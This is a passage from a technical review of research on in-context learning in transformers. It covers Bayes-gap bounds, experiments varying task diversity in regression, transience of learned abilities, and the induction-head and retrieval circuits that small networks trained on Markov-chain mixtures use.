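$$\mathbb E\big[(f(x)-M)^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(M-B)^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\,|\,\text{context})\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}} .$$

There is no cross term because $f(x)$ has mean $B$ given the context. This decomposition is the squared-error counterpart of splitting the next-token loss into an entropy and a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Better training can reduce the Bayes gap, but the posterior variance is the same for every network, and only more examples in the prompt can reduce it.

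For a simplified transformer trained on $N$ prompts with $L$ examples each, Wakayama and Suzuki prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\text{Bayes gap}\;\lesssim\; m^{-2\alpha/d}+\frac{m}{LN}+\frac1N .$$

Here $m$ is the number of features the network computes from the examples, $\alpha$ measures how smooth the ideal predictor is, and $d$ is the number of coordinates in one input–output pair. More features let the network approximate the ideal predictor more closely but require more data to fit. Longer training prompts reduce the middle term but not the last, so in this bound they can't fully replace more prompts, each with its own function.

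The posterior variance has a separate bound with two parts. The first is the error from not knowing which family the function belongs to, which shrinks exponentially with the number of examples if each example, on average, gives some evidence against the wrong families. The second is the worst-case error of the best possible method for learning a function within the right family. Short prompts therefore mainly test whether a model can identify the type of task, while longer ones test how well it learns the particular function.

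In experiments with a GPT-2-style transformer and two families of functions, the Bayes gap generally fell as either $N$ or $L$ increased. With enough training, the network's error closely followed that of the exact Bayesian predictor. After a few examples, the network's error also approached that of a predictor given the family in advance. The network used ordinary attention, but the bound on the Bayes gap applies to a simplified architecture that gives every example equal weight.

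Each prompt has a new function, so the test functions are unseen tasks, although they come from families seen in training. Unlike the theorem of Xie and colleagues, this theorem therefore guarantees good performance on unseen tasks, given enough training prompts. But the prompts have the same format in training and testing, so the proof avoids the unnatural joins that made the earlier proof difficult. The Bayes gap is also an average, so a network with a small gap could still be far from the ideal predictor on rare prompts.

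The bound applies to the network with the lowest training loss among all those the architecture can represent. Wakayama and Suzuki assume that training finds this network and do not analyse how gradient descent would reach it.

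## Training experiments that vary the number of tasks

The GINC experiments used five training tasks, and the networks failed on all others. At the opposite extreme, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained transformers on linear regression with a new task for every sequence. For each sequence they drew a weight vector $w$ and a series of inputs $x$ from a standard normal distribution in 20 dimensions, and gave each input the output $w^{\top}x$ without noise. The network had 9.5 million parameters and predicted each output from the examples before it. Training used 32 million weight vectors in total.

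The best method for this problem is least squares, which needs 20 examples to determine a 20-dimensional vector and makes no error afterwards. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Networks that Garg and colleagues trained on sparse linear functions, small neural networks and decision trees did about as well as standard algorithms for those problems, or better.

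With unlimited tasks, the memorising and generalising predictors are the same, so this experiment can't distinguish them. A smaller test in the same paper comes closer. When the training sequences used only 10,000 weight vectors, the error on new vectors stayed close to that of a network trained on unlimited vectors, and even 1,000 vectors gave partial success. Picking the best of the 10,000 vectors for each new task would have left an error of about 0.5, so the network was not just looking up the nearest training task. But the memorising predictor averages over many training vectors, and Garg and colleagues did not compare their network with that average.

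### Regression with a fixed list of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of training tasks, $D$, from a handful to about a million. For each $D$, they drew $D$ weight vectors, one per task, from a standard normal distribution in eight dimensions and kept them fixed. Each training sequence used one of these vectors, chosen with equal probability, and 16 fresh inputs. The outputs had noise of variance $\sigma^2=0.25$.

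Both ideal predictors first estimate a weight vector $\hat w$ from the examples so far, $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, and then answer $\hat w^{\top}x$ for the next input. With normally distributed noise, the likelihood of the examples under a vector $w_i$ falls exponentially with its squared error. The equal prior weights cancel, so the memorising predictor uses

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{D} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,w_i}{\sum_{l=1}^{D} e^{-E_l/2\sigma^2}},\qquad E_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-w_i^{\top}x_j)^2 .$$

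For the generalising predictor, the prior is the normal distribution from which the vectors came. The logarithm of the posterior is then, up to a constant, $-\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2/2\sigma^2-\lVert w\rVert^2/2$, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $y$ lists the outputs. This is quadratic in $w$, so its maximum is also the posterior mean. Setting the gradient to zero gives ridge regression:

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y .$$

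The memorising predictor and ridge regression can give very different estimates, even in one dimension. Suppose the training slopes are 1 and −1, and the context is a single example with $x=1$ and $y=1$. The memorising predictor estimates a slope of 0.999, while ridge regression estimates 0.8 because its prior pulls estimates towards zero. If the example is instead $x=1$, $y=3$, from an unseen task with slope 3, ridge regression estimates 2.4 and gets closer to 3 with more examples, while the memorising predictor estimates 1 and can never go higher.

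Because the predictors disagree, a network's outputs reveal which one it resembles. Raventós and colleagues gave the network and both predictors the same prompts and measured the average squared difference between their answers,

$$\Delta=\mathbb E\Big[\frac{1}{Kd}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f_k-\hat y_k\big)^2\Big],$$

where $f_k$ is the network's $k$th answer, $\hat y_k$ is the ideal predictor's, $K$ is 16 and $d$ is the dimension. They did this for seen and unseen tasks separately. This is more informative than the loss, since two methods can have the same loss and make different errors.

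### The task-diversity threshold

Up to about $2^6$ (64) tasks, the network's loss closely followed that of the memorising predictor. The network was nearly optimal on seen tasks and poor on unseen ones. With more tasks, it moved gradually towards ridge regression and did much better on unseen tasks than the memorising predictor, though its loss on seen tasks was higher.

The paper is well known for a different, much larger threshold, above which extra training data moves the network towards a different predictor. Raventós and colleagues kept the list of tasks fixed and increased the number of training sequences. Below roughly $2^{14}$ tasks, the extra data brought the network closer to the memorising predictor, but from $2^{15}$ tasks upwards it brought the network closer to ridge regression. The second result is unexpected because the memorising predictor minimises the training loss. Networks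 can handle unseen tasks fairly well even below this threshold. Doubling the batch size and doubling the number of steps gave the same threshold.

| Setting | Threshold (number of tasks) |
|---|---|
| Base network (8 layers), 8 dimensions | between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ |
| Small network (4 layers), 8 dimensions | about $2^{11.5}$, or 2,900 |
| Base network, weights from a Laplace distribution | between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ |
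| Larger network (12 layers), 8, 16 and 32 dimensions | about $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ |

The threshold doubled each time the dimension doubled, which is slower than the exponential growth in the number of tasks needed to cover the space densely. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, lowered the threshold but left the network's answers further from ridge regression. Making the small network wider or deeper raised the threshold, while widening the base network had no effect.

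To test whether the networks above the threshold were merely undertrained and would eventually have specialised, Raventós and colleagues trained small networks for two million steps, four times as long as before. With up to $2^{10}$ tasks, the distance to ridge regression fell to a minimum and then rose. The time to reach the minimum grew roughly as $D^{0.47}$, where $D$ is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks should take about twice as long. With more than $2^{10}$ tasks, the distance was still falling at the end of training, after the time at which this rule predicted the minimum. This is good evidence against simple undertraining, but no finite run can rule out a later rise.

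Another possibility is that the network stores the training vectors imprecisely, and this imprecision happens to cover new tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each training vector in the memorising predictor's prior with a small normal distribution, choosing the width that gave the best results on unseen tasks. When trained on $2^{13}$ or more tasks, the network still did better than this modified predictor. It also matched ridge regression on tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks when trained on $2^{15}$ tasks, but not when trained on $2^{10}$.

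### Counting tasks and data per task

The experimenters made the tasks themselves. They knew how many there were, gave each the same frequency and drew them from a known distribution, so they could calculate both ideal predictors exactly. But nobody has a list of the tasks in a web corpus, some tasks are surely far more common than others, and the generalising predictor is undefined without a known wider distribution. A threshold of $2^{14}$ regression vectors therefore can't be converted into a number of language tasks. The experiments do show that a network can learn a general method from a finite list of tasks, even though a specialised method would have a lower training loss.

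Changing the number of equally frequent tasks also changes the amount of data per task if the total stays fixed, so doubling the number of tasks halves the data for each one. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) separates these effects using a mixture in which a group of rare tasks shares a tenth of the training data. As more tasks were added to this group, the network stopped retrieving them from memory. When each rare task instead kept a fixed share of the data, retrieval continued at every group size tested, up to 256 tasks. The paper concludes that the shrinking data per task causes the change and that larger networks delay it.

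This fits the lower part of the range that Raventós and colleagues studied, where more data per task also favoured memorising. It does not explain the upper part, where more data per task had the opposite effect, because 256 tasks is far below their threshold. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) includes a similar control, in which one network with 16 training tasks gets twice the usual training so that it trains on each task as often as a network with eight.

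### The dispute over "non-Bayesian"

Raventós and colleagues use "non-Bayesian" narrowly, to mean that above the threshold the network departs from the posterior predictive whose prior is its own training mixture. This departure raises its training loss. But ridge regression is also a posterior predictive, with a normal prior over all weight vectors, so one can argue that the network is Bayesian under a wider prior. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) takes this view and reads the experiments as indicating that task diversity determines which prior the network follows. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) even cites the experiments as evidence that transformers learn the Bayes-optimal predictor.

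Both descriptions fit the same outputs. The experiment with Laplace-distributed weights counts against the worry that the wider prior can be chosen afterwards to fit whatever the network did. In that experiment, ridge regression is no longer the best method for unseen tasks. Networks trained on enough tasks still approached the performance of one trained on unlimited Laplace tasks, so they seem to have learned the shape of the distribution from a finite sample. The wider-prior reading doesn't explain why training on a finite list of tasks should lead to that prior when a prior restricted to the list gives a lower loss.

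Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, show that the memorising predictor can also succeed on new functions. They trained a transformer on a finite set of sine curves and straight lines, and it could fit slightly sloped sine curves, which it had never seen. The exact posterior average over the training functions can fit them too, because a weighted average of sines and lines can be a sloped sine curve. Showing that a network is doing something else therefore requires comparing its predictions with that average, as Raventós and colleagues did.

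The same paper shows where such averaging fails. Suppose the prior contains only coins that land heads with probability 0.3 or 0.6, and the actual coin is fair. On average, each flip adds about 0.07 nats of evidence for the 0.6 coin, so after 100 flips the odds typically favour it by about 800 to 1. The forecast starts at 0.45, passes close to the correct value and then settles at 0.6. Müller and colleagues also point out that the posterior is undefined for contexts with zero probability in training, so a network may do anything there. An undefined posterior can't explain the regression results, because normally distributed noise makes every output possible under every task, and the memorising predictor is therefore always defined. Above the threshold, the network also departs from that predictor on seen tasks, not just unseen ones.

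*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) proposes a different label, "non-Bayesian pre-training". It considers a theory in which training resembles Bayesian inference over the network's weights, with more data favouring solutions with lower loss. Under this theory, researchers need to explain why training does not reach the memorising solution, though the paper adds that it is unclear how closely real training follows the theory. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) avoids the dispute by measuring a network against the Bayesian predictor without assuming that the two match. This seems the most useful convention, provided one specifies the predictor's prior.

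### Losing the general method with further training

Below the threshold, a network can learn the general method and then lose it. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) repeated the regression experiment and tracked the loss on unseen tasks throughout training. With $2^7$ to $2^{11}$ tasks, the network first matched ridge regression on unseen tasks and then got worse, and its final predictions fell between those of ridge regression and the memorising predictor. With up to $2^6$ tasks it never fully learned to handle unseen tasks, and with $2^{12}$ or more it still matched ridge regression at the end of training. Losing an ability during training is called transience, and it also occurs in networks trained on Markov chains.

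Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied transience in a classification task with 1,600 handwritten characters and 20 images of each. Every training sequence contained eight labeled images followed by a ninth to classify. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, and three showed a different character as a distraction. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from a matching image in the context or learn all 1,600 labels in its weights.

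Two tests separated these strategies. In one, the context contained four images of each of two characters, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random for each sequence. Only a network that used the context could score above 50%. In the other, the context contained no images of the character to be classified, so the network had to have learned its label during training.

Earlier experiments with these settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, when the network's ability to use the context was still improving. Singh and colleagues ran most of theirs for up to 50 million steps. Accuracy on the random-label test rose to a peak and then declined, while accuracy on the stored-label test slowly increased. The training loss kept falling throughout, so it did not show that the network was losing its ability to use the context.

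Deeper networks did not prevent the decline, but more characters, wider networks and moderately unequal character frequencies delayed or slowed it. In one comparison with the total fixed at 256,000 images, 12,800 characters with 20 images each gave a higher peak and a slower decline than 1,600 characters with 160 images each. The number of classes therefore mattered more than the amount of data, as the number of tasks does in regression. A penalty on large weights seemed to stop the decline within the time tested, but the network then learned few or no labels in its weights.

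Here, in-context learning gives way to stored labels, and a network that has stored every label can ignore the context. This differs from the memorising predictor, which needs the context to work out which training task applies. In both cases, training first produces a method that works on new tasks and later replaces it with one that does not. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, but they suggest that the many rare words in natural language may postpone the effect in those models.

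### Training on part of the task space

Raventós and colleagues drew unseen tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the training tasks were a random sample of the whole space. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when training leaves out an entire region. Their tasks were weight vectors of length one in ten dimensions, which form the surface of a sphere. They trained networks on vectors within some angle of a fixed direction, a region called a spherical cap, and tested them at every angle up to the opposite side. In the main experiments, each sequence had a new vector, so the number of tasks was unlimited.

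Networks trained on caps of less than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Those trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere. With noise of variance 0.25, this transition occurred at about 135°. The transition angle stayed near 120° for networks with two, three or ten layers and for spaces of different dimensions, whereas the threshold in the number of tasks rises with dimension.

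In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, so the network is extrapolating to only the remaining 6%, although these are the tasks least like the training ones. Coverage alone does not explain the result, however, because the change also came at about 120° in three dimensions, where the cap covers only 75% of the surface.

The ideal predictor for a cap fails outside it, because with enough examples it converges to the vector in the cap closest to the true one. Networks trained on caps of 45° or more outperformed this predictor on the opposite side of the sphere. Raventós and colleagues found the same kind of departure from the training prior, even though the networks trained on caps had unlimited tasks. Specialisation also helped when there were few examples, as networks trained on narrow caps were then more accurate on seen tasks than ordinary least squares.

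Goddard and colleagues then varied both the width of the cap and the number of tasks, training 480 networks on 4 to 2,048 tasks each. Networks trained on too few tasks failed even on new tasks inside the cap. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap handled new tasks only inside it. Networks handled new tasks across the whole sphere when the training tasks were numerous and widely spread, and a wider spread reduced the number needed. The number of tasks is therefore an incomplete measure of diversity, since networks can generalize less well from a thousand similar tasks than from a few hundred varied ones.

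Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, give an exact answer for a simpler model, a single layer of linear attention (attention without its usual softmax step). They draw training vectors from several low-dimensional subspaces, such as two different planes through the origin. They then prove that, with long enough prompts, the best such network can solve any task in the span of those subspaces, meaning any task that is a sum of vectors from them. This includes combinations that never occur in training. If the span has $q$ dimensions and the test tasks come from a $q$-dimensional subspace tilted away from it by an angle $\theta$, the expected squared error approaches

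$$q\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2 .$$

The formula holds because the network recovers only the part of the weight vector that lies in the span. The part it misses has expected squared length $q\sin^2\theta$. With $q=10$, no noise and a tilt of 30°, the error is 2.5, and more examples do not reduce it. Always predicting zero gives an error of 10.

The theorem is less surprising than it may seem, because in the long-prompt limit a layer of linear attention depends on the training tasks only through their covariance, which can be the same for a mixture of two separate subspaces and a distribution over everything they span. Experiments with a GPT-2-style transformer provide stronger evidence, since that model could in principle distinguish the two but also succeeded inside the span and failed outside it. The same happened with nonlinear functions built from cosines or polynomials. *Learning Linear Regression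 with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) likewise derives an error that grows with the mismatch between the structure of the training and test tasks.

Kwon and colleagues present their result as an explanation of why in-context learning seems to extend beyond the training distribution, including in the sphere experiments, but it can only be part of the explanation. Even a very narrow cap contains ten linearly independent vectors, so it spans the whole space, and the theorem's condition holds at every cap angle. Yet the transformers that Goddard and colleagues trained on narrow caps failed on most of the sphere. Spanning the space may be necessary for solving all linear tasks, but it was not sufficient for these networks. No proof yet accounts for the change near 120°.

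## Markov-chain mixtures and the formation of induction heads

In the regression experiments, researchers compared a network's answers with those of ideal predictors, which reveals little about how the network computes them. Markov chains make that computation easier to find because, when the latent task is a transition matrix, the generalising predictor only has to count which states have followed the current one. An induction head already performs most of this computation.

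### Counting transitions

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on Markov chains with $k = 2$ or $3$ states. For every training sequence they drew a new transition matrix $P$, choosing each row independently and uniformly from all distributions over the $k$ states. Each row therefore has a Dirichlet prior with all parameters equal to one, the same prior that gives the add-one rule for urns.

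Let $c_{ij}$ be the number of moves from state $i$ to state $j$ in the context. Given the matrix and the first state, the rest of the context has probability

$$\prod_i\prod_j P_{ij}^{\,c_{ij}} .$$

The product splits into one factor per row, and the rows are independent under the prior, so they are also independent under the posterior. Each row then behaves like a separate urn, from which the chain draws whenever it is in state $i$. If the current state is $i$, the add-one rule gives the next state $j$ the probability

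$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k},\qquad N_i=\sum_j c_{ij} .$$

For example, a chain with three states might produce the context A, B, A, C, A, B, B, A. The current state is A, which has been followed twice by B and once by C, so the rule gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6. A predictor that only counted how often each state occurs would give A the highest probability, because A makes up half the context, even though A has never followed itself.

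| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token frequencies | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Pair frequencies | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Pair frequencies with add-one | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The formula is slightly inexact for the data that Edelman and colleagues used. They drew the first state from the chain's long-run distribution, so that state carries some evidence about the matrix that the counts don't include. The difference is negligible in long contexts.

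### The two-layer circuit

Edelman and colleagues proved that a transformer with two attention layers and one head per layer can compute the pair frequencies. As in any induction head, the first layer stores each token's predecessor alongside it:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | A | C | A | B | B | A |
| Stored predecessor | none | A | B | A | C | A | B | B |

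In the second layer, the last position attends equally to positions 2, 4 and 6, because its token, A, is stored there. Their own tokens are B, C and B, so averaging them gives B a probability of two thirds and C one third, as in the second row of the earlier table.

Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. It averages over all earlier continuations instead of copying one. In their experiments, one-layer transformers never found the solution. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are still enough for chains of any order, in which the next state depends on several previous states. An earlier construction with one head per layer used three layers.

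The circuit leaves out the "plus one", so it assigns zero probability to any transition that has not yet occurred. This hardly matters in long contexts with few states, but it matters more when there are many possible contexts and each is rare.

### The simpler rule comes first and delays the better one

During training, the networks first predicted all states with about equal probability. The loss then dropped quickly to the level of a predictor based on single-token frequencies and stayed near it for a long time. A second sharp drop brought it close to the Bayesian optimum. To confirm that these plateaus matched the rules, Edelman and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions and each rule's. On the plateau, the predictions were much closer to single-token frequencies. At the second drop, the divergence from the pair rule fell while the divergence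 from the single-token rule rose. By then, the attention patterns matched the two-layer construction.

Edelman and colleagues varied the training chains to test whether the simpler rule helps a network learn the pair rule or holds it back. At one extreme, single-token frequencies were the best possible guide to the next state, and at the other they carried no information about it. All the networks were evaluated on the original chains. Those trained without useful single-token frequencies learned the pair rule much faster and had no long plateau, so the simpler rule appears to delay learning. However, the altered chains differ from the originals in other ways, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the simpler rule. With two states, for instance, single-token frequencies are uninformative only if both states are equally likely to switch, which makes the two rows of the transition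 matrix depend on each other.

An analysis of a simplified linear model suggests why the delay occurs. After one step of gradient descent, the second layer already leans towards matching identical tokens, but the first layer's gradient favours the current position instead of the previous one. A first layer that looks at the current position, combined with a second layer that has not yet learned to match, produces the single-token rule. The gradient favours looking one position back only on the second step, once the second layer has begun to match tokens. The analysis also predicts that the first layer should temporarily favour looking back any odd number of positions, although only a distance of one is useful. Edelman and colleagues found this pattern in real transformers shortly before the second drop in the loss.

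When each token depended on the previous two, networks with three heads per layer went through four stages, adding a final stage in which they learned the rule for triples. Networks with one head per layer never did better than the pair rule. There are several competing theories of why networks learn these rules in this order.

### Four algorithms for a fixed list of chains

A network cannot memorise the chains if every training sequence comes from a new one. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) instead drew a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 transition matrices and generated all the training sequences from it. They used chains with 10 states, sequences of 512 tokens, and a two-layer transformer.

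In this setting a network faces two choices. It can use single-token or pair frequencies, and it can either estimate the next-state probabilities from the context alone (inference) or work out which training chain produced the context (retrieval). The combinations give four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Evidence from the context | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token inference | How often each state occurs | Those frequencies |
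| Pair inference | How often each transition occurs | The add-one rule for the current state |
| Single-token retrieval | How well the state frequencies fit each training chain | The training chains' rows for the current state, averaged by fit |
| Pair retrieval | How well the transitions fit each training chain | The same average, with more accurate weights |

Let $T_n$ be the $n$th training matrix, $\pi_n$ its long-run distribution over states and $p_n$ its frequency in training. The two retrieval algorithms weight chain $n$ in proportion to

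$$p_n\prod_{j}\pi_n(x_j)\quad\text{(single tokens)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad p_n\prod_{j}T_n(x_{j-1},x_j)\quad\text{(pairs)} .$$

Pair inference is the generalising predictor, and pair retrieval is the memorising predictor. The single-token versions are cruder because they ignore transitions. Suppose two training chains each have states A and B, and one stays in its current state with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.1. Both spend half their time in each state, so single-token retrieval cannot tell them apart. After five A's in a row, pair retrieval favours the first chain by $9^4 = 6{,}561$ to 1, because each of the four transitions is nine times as likely under that chain.

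Park and colleagues used two tests to tell which algorithm a network resembled. First, they shuffled the tokens in a context, which preserves the single-token frequencies but scrambles the transitions. A large change in the predictions indicates that the network uses pairs of adjacent tokens. Second, to detect retrieval, they gave the network a sequence from an unseen chain, calculated the transition matrix implied by its predictions, and compared that matrix with the training matrices and with an equally large set of new random matrices. If the implied matrix is closer to the training set, this shows that the network is drawing on memorised chains.

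The tests divided the experiments into four regions, one for each algorithm. After 839 training steps, performance on unseen chains was slightly better with more training chains up to $2^6$ (64), and then jumped. Above this number, the networks did almost equally well on seen and unseen chains. But with $2^7$ chains, this did not last. An induction head formed after about 600 steps, and the error fell on both kinds of chain. With further training, the error on unseen chains rose again as the network drifted from pair inference to pair retrieval. Singh and colleagues found the same transience in image classification. Here, pair retrieval also has the lower training loss of the two algorithms.

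A weighted average of the four algorithms reproduced the networks' predictions almost perfectly. Park and colleagues fitted the weights using only seen chains, and the same weights predicted the rise and fall in performance on unseen chains. A good fit to the outputs does not prove that a network contains four separate mechanisms, but they also found some evidence inside the network. They could reconstruct the training matrices from its feed-forward neurons after it had returned to retrieval, but not while it was using pair inference.

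The figure of 64 chains depends heavily on the set-up. When Park and colleagues made the network four times as wide, pair inference appeared only with $2^{10}$ chains, 16 times as many. With two states instead of ten, even $2^{11}$ chains were not enough for pair inference to become dominant, presumably because a two-state matrix has only two free numbers to store. When each token recorded the latest transition as well as the state, the single-token retrieval phase disappeared, since the network could count transitions without first building a circuit to find them. With learned position encodings and $2^7$ chains, networks used single-token retrieval for a long time before either pair algorithm replaced it.

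### The circuit behind each algorithm

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, repeated this experiment and looked for the circuits. Their chains also had 10 states, and their transformer had two layers, each with an attention head followed by a feed-forward network. They treated the transformer as a graph whose edges carry vectors from one component to another. To test whether an edge mattered, they replaced its vector with the average over many inputs and measured how much the forecasts changed. The edges that mattered formed a different sparse circuit for each algorithm. With minor changes, networks restricted to these circuits kept much of their performance.

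For single-token inference, the first attention layer averages over the whole context, and the feed-forward network turns the average directly into a prediction, so the current state has almost no effect on it. Single-token retrieval starts with the same average but combines it with the current state, and the two feed-forward networks use both to look up a stored transition matrix.

Pair inference uses the induction circuit described above, in which the second attention layer selects positions whose predecessor matches the current state. In pair retrieval, the first attention layer also copies the previous state, but the second does no matching. It attends to the whole context about equally. The computation has three steps:

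1. The first layer converts each neighbouring pair of states into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i)$.
2. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the context.
3. The second feed-forward network combines the average with the current state to produce a forecast.

In symbols,

$$\varphi_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i),\qquad \hat\pi_n=\psi(s_n,\varphi_n),$$

where $\hat\pi_n$ is the forecast and $\psi$ stands for the second feed-forward network. Gibson and colleagues call the circuit a task recognition head and $\varphi_n$ a task vector, since it encodes which chain the network has inferred.

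The first feed-forward network is essential because $\lambda$ has to be nonlinear. If $\lambda$ were a sum $u(s_{i-1})+v(s_i)$, the average would depend only on how often each state occurs, apart from the two ends of the sequence, and not on which states follow which. Studies of attention-only transformers could therefore find the induction circuit but would have missed this one.

The best evidence that $\varphi_n$ encodes the chain is an intervention by Gibson and colleagues. They took the task vector from a sequence generated by chain B and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from chain A. The network then predicted according to B's transition matrix. During training, the vectors from different chains separated into clusters, and their information about the chain's identity approached the maximum of 6 bits for 64 chains. Linear decoders also recovered the posterior over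 chains from the vectors better than they recovered the transition counts.

However, this circuit does not always memorise. Gibson and colleagues built a reduced model with only the three steps above, so it could not form an induction head. When they trained it on unlimited chains with a task vector of about $10^2=100$ dimensions, enough to hold a full transition matrix, it came close to the pair-inference rule. The feed-forward network read the transition statistics directly from the average. The full transformer could also do this if it was wide enough and its second attention layer was forced to attend evenly. An induction head is therefore the natural solution for a transformer because it needs little capacity, but good performance on unseen chains does not prove that a network has one.

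### Why the induction head appears suddenly

To explain the jump from single-token to pair inference, Gibson and colleagues reduced an attention-only transformer to eight parameters and a set of position weights. They found that two quantities control the change: $\delta$, how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and $\beta$, how strongly the second layer matches stored states to the current one. A rough calculation suggests that neither lowers the loss without the other, so the loss should be flat in both directions at the start, and training could stall.

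A more careful calculation shows that two small statistical biases get training started. First, a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to its state from two steps earlier: with 10 states, the average probability is about 10.8% rather than 10%. Looking at the previous state therefore helps a little, even without matching, which makes $\delta$ grow. Second, at earlier occurrences of the states that often follow the current one, the current state is slightly over-represented in the averaged context. Matching therefore helps a little too, which makes $\beta$ grow. Once both parameters are large enough, the softmax amplifies their effect and the loss drops sharply.

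Gibson and colleagues tested the account by resampling the second-to-last state of each sequence, which removes the bias towards returning. As predicted, $\delta$ then grew with the square of training time instead of linearly. The theory also predicts that the induction head takes longer to form when sequences are longer. When only the last prediction counts towards the loss, the time should grow roughly in proportion to $N/\log N$, where $N$ is the sequence length. This held in the reduced model and in a more ordinary transformer trained with a simple optimiser. The theory does not capture the effects of more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings.

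### Two thresholds in the number of chains

At the start of training, networks used single-token inference whatever the number of chains, $K$. Below a threshold of about 94 chains, they then moved to single-token retrieval and gradually to pair retrieval. Above it, they formed an induction head. At $K = 94$, 64 training runs were started from different random weights. The induction head formed early in some of them, and in the rest it had still not formed after 50,000 steps.

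Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to a race between circuits. The time needed to form an induction head hardly depends on $K$, but memorising takes longer when there are more chains. Whichever circuit becomes useful first then suppresses the other. To see how, suppose the forecast is a mixture $\vartheta\hat\pi_a+(1-\vartheta)\hat\pi_b$ of two circuits' forecasts. Training raises $\vartheta$ whenever circuit $a$ gives the correct next state a higher probability than $b$ does. Each circuit also receives a learning signal proportional to its share of the mixture, so the circuit with the larger share keeps improving while the other stalls, even if the other would eventually have been better.

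Two interventions support this explanation. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the first layer's attention to the previous state, the threshold roughly doubled. This change left the network's capacity the same, so a shortage of capacity can't explain the increase. When they sped up memorisation by giving the second feed-forward network the chain's identity, the threshold rose about tenfold. Faster memorisation may also explain why the wider networks of Park and colleagues needed more chains for pair inference.

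A network that forms an induction head first may not keep it. When the number of chains $K$ was more than 94 but less than about 7,000, the network used pair inference for a while and eventually switched to pair retrieval. The wait before the switch grew roughly as $(7{,}000-K)^{-2}$. Under this law, going from 3,500 to 5,250 chains halves the distance to the threshold and makes the wait four times as long. Beyond the threshold, the network should never switch. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, because confirming that a network never switches would require unlimited training. A separate extrapolation, based on the share of chains that networks had memorised, gave about 5,000.

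Limited capacity is the proposed cause of this upper threshold. In the reduced model of the retrieval circuit, adding a second hidden layer to the encoder barely changed the threshold, but removing a layer from the decoder lowered it by a factor of ten. The threshold also rose about exponentially with the size of the task vector, up to roughly 100 dimensions. Turning the chain's code back into a transition matrix therefore seems harder than recognising the chain. This evidence is less direct than the evidence for the race, because it comes from the reduced model.

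The upper threshold looks like the counterpart of the one Raventós and colleagues found in regression, where further training favoured memorising below about $2^{14}$ tasks and the general method above. The two thresholds also help reconcile earlier explanations of the change from memorising to generalising. Some researchers had described it as a competition between learning speeds and others as a limit on capacity, and both can be right for different numbers of tasks.

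### Smoothing the counts

The induction circuit of Edelman and colleagues produces raw frequencies, while the Bayesian rule adds one to each count. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) showed in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* that the same circuit can compensate for this difference in two ways. They studied chains in which the next token depends on the last $k$ tokens. With a vocabulary of five tokens and $k=2$, there are 25 possible contexts, so each context occurs only two or three times on average in a sequence of 64 tokens.

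One method uses the special token that many language models place at the beginning of every sequence. The second-layer head can give this token a fixed amount of attention, which adds a constant to every count if the token contributes equally to all predictions. In the three-state example, suppose the head gives the beginning token three times the weight of a matching position. Half the attention then goes to the beginning token and a sixth to each of the three matches. The predicted probabilities of A, B and C are then 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6, the same as under the add-one rule.

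The other method relies on attention that is not perfectly sharp. Let $m_s$ be the number of the last $k$ tokens that agree with the corresponding tokens before position $s$. The head can give that position a weight of $e^{\beta m_s}$. With $k=2$ and $\beta=2$, a full match has a weight of about 55, a match on one token about 7, and no match 1. When the full context has never occurred before, partial matches take over automatically. Combining the two methods, the probability of token $a$ is

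$$\frac{e^{\kappa}/V+\sum_{s:\,x_s=a}e^{\beta m_s}}{e^{\kappa}+\sum_{s}e^{\beta m_s}},$$

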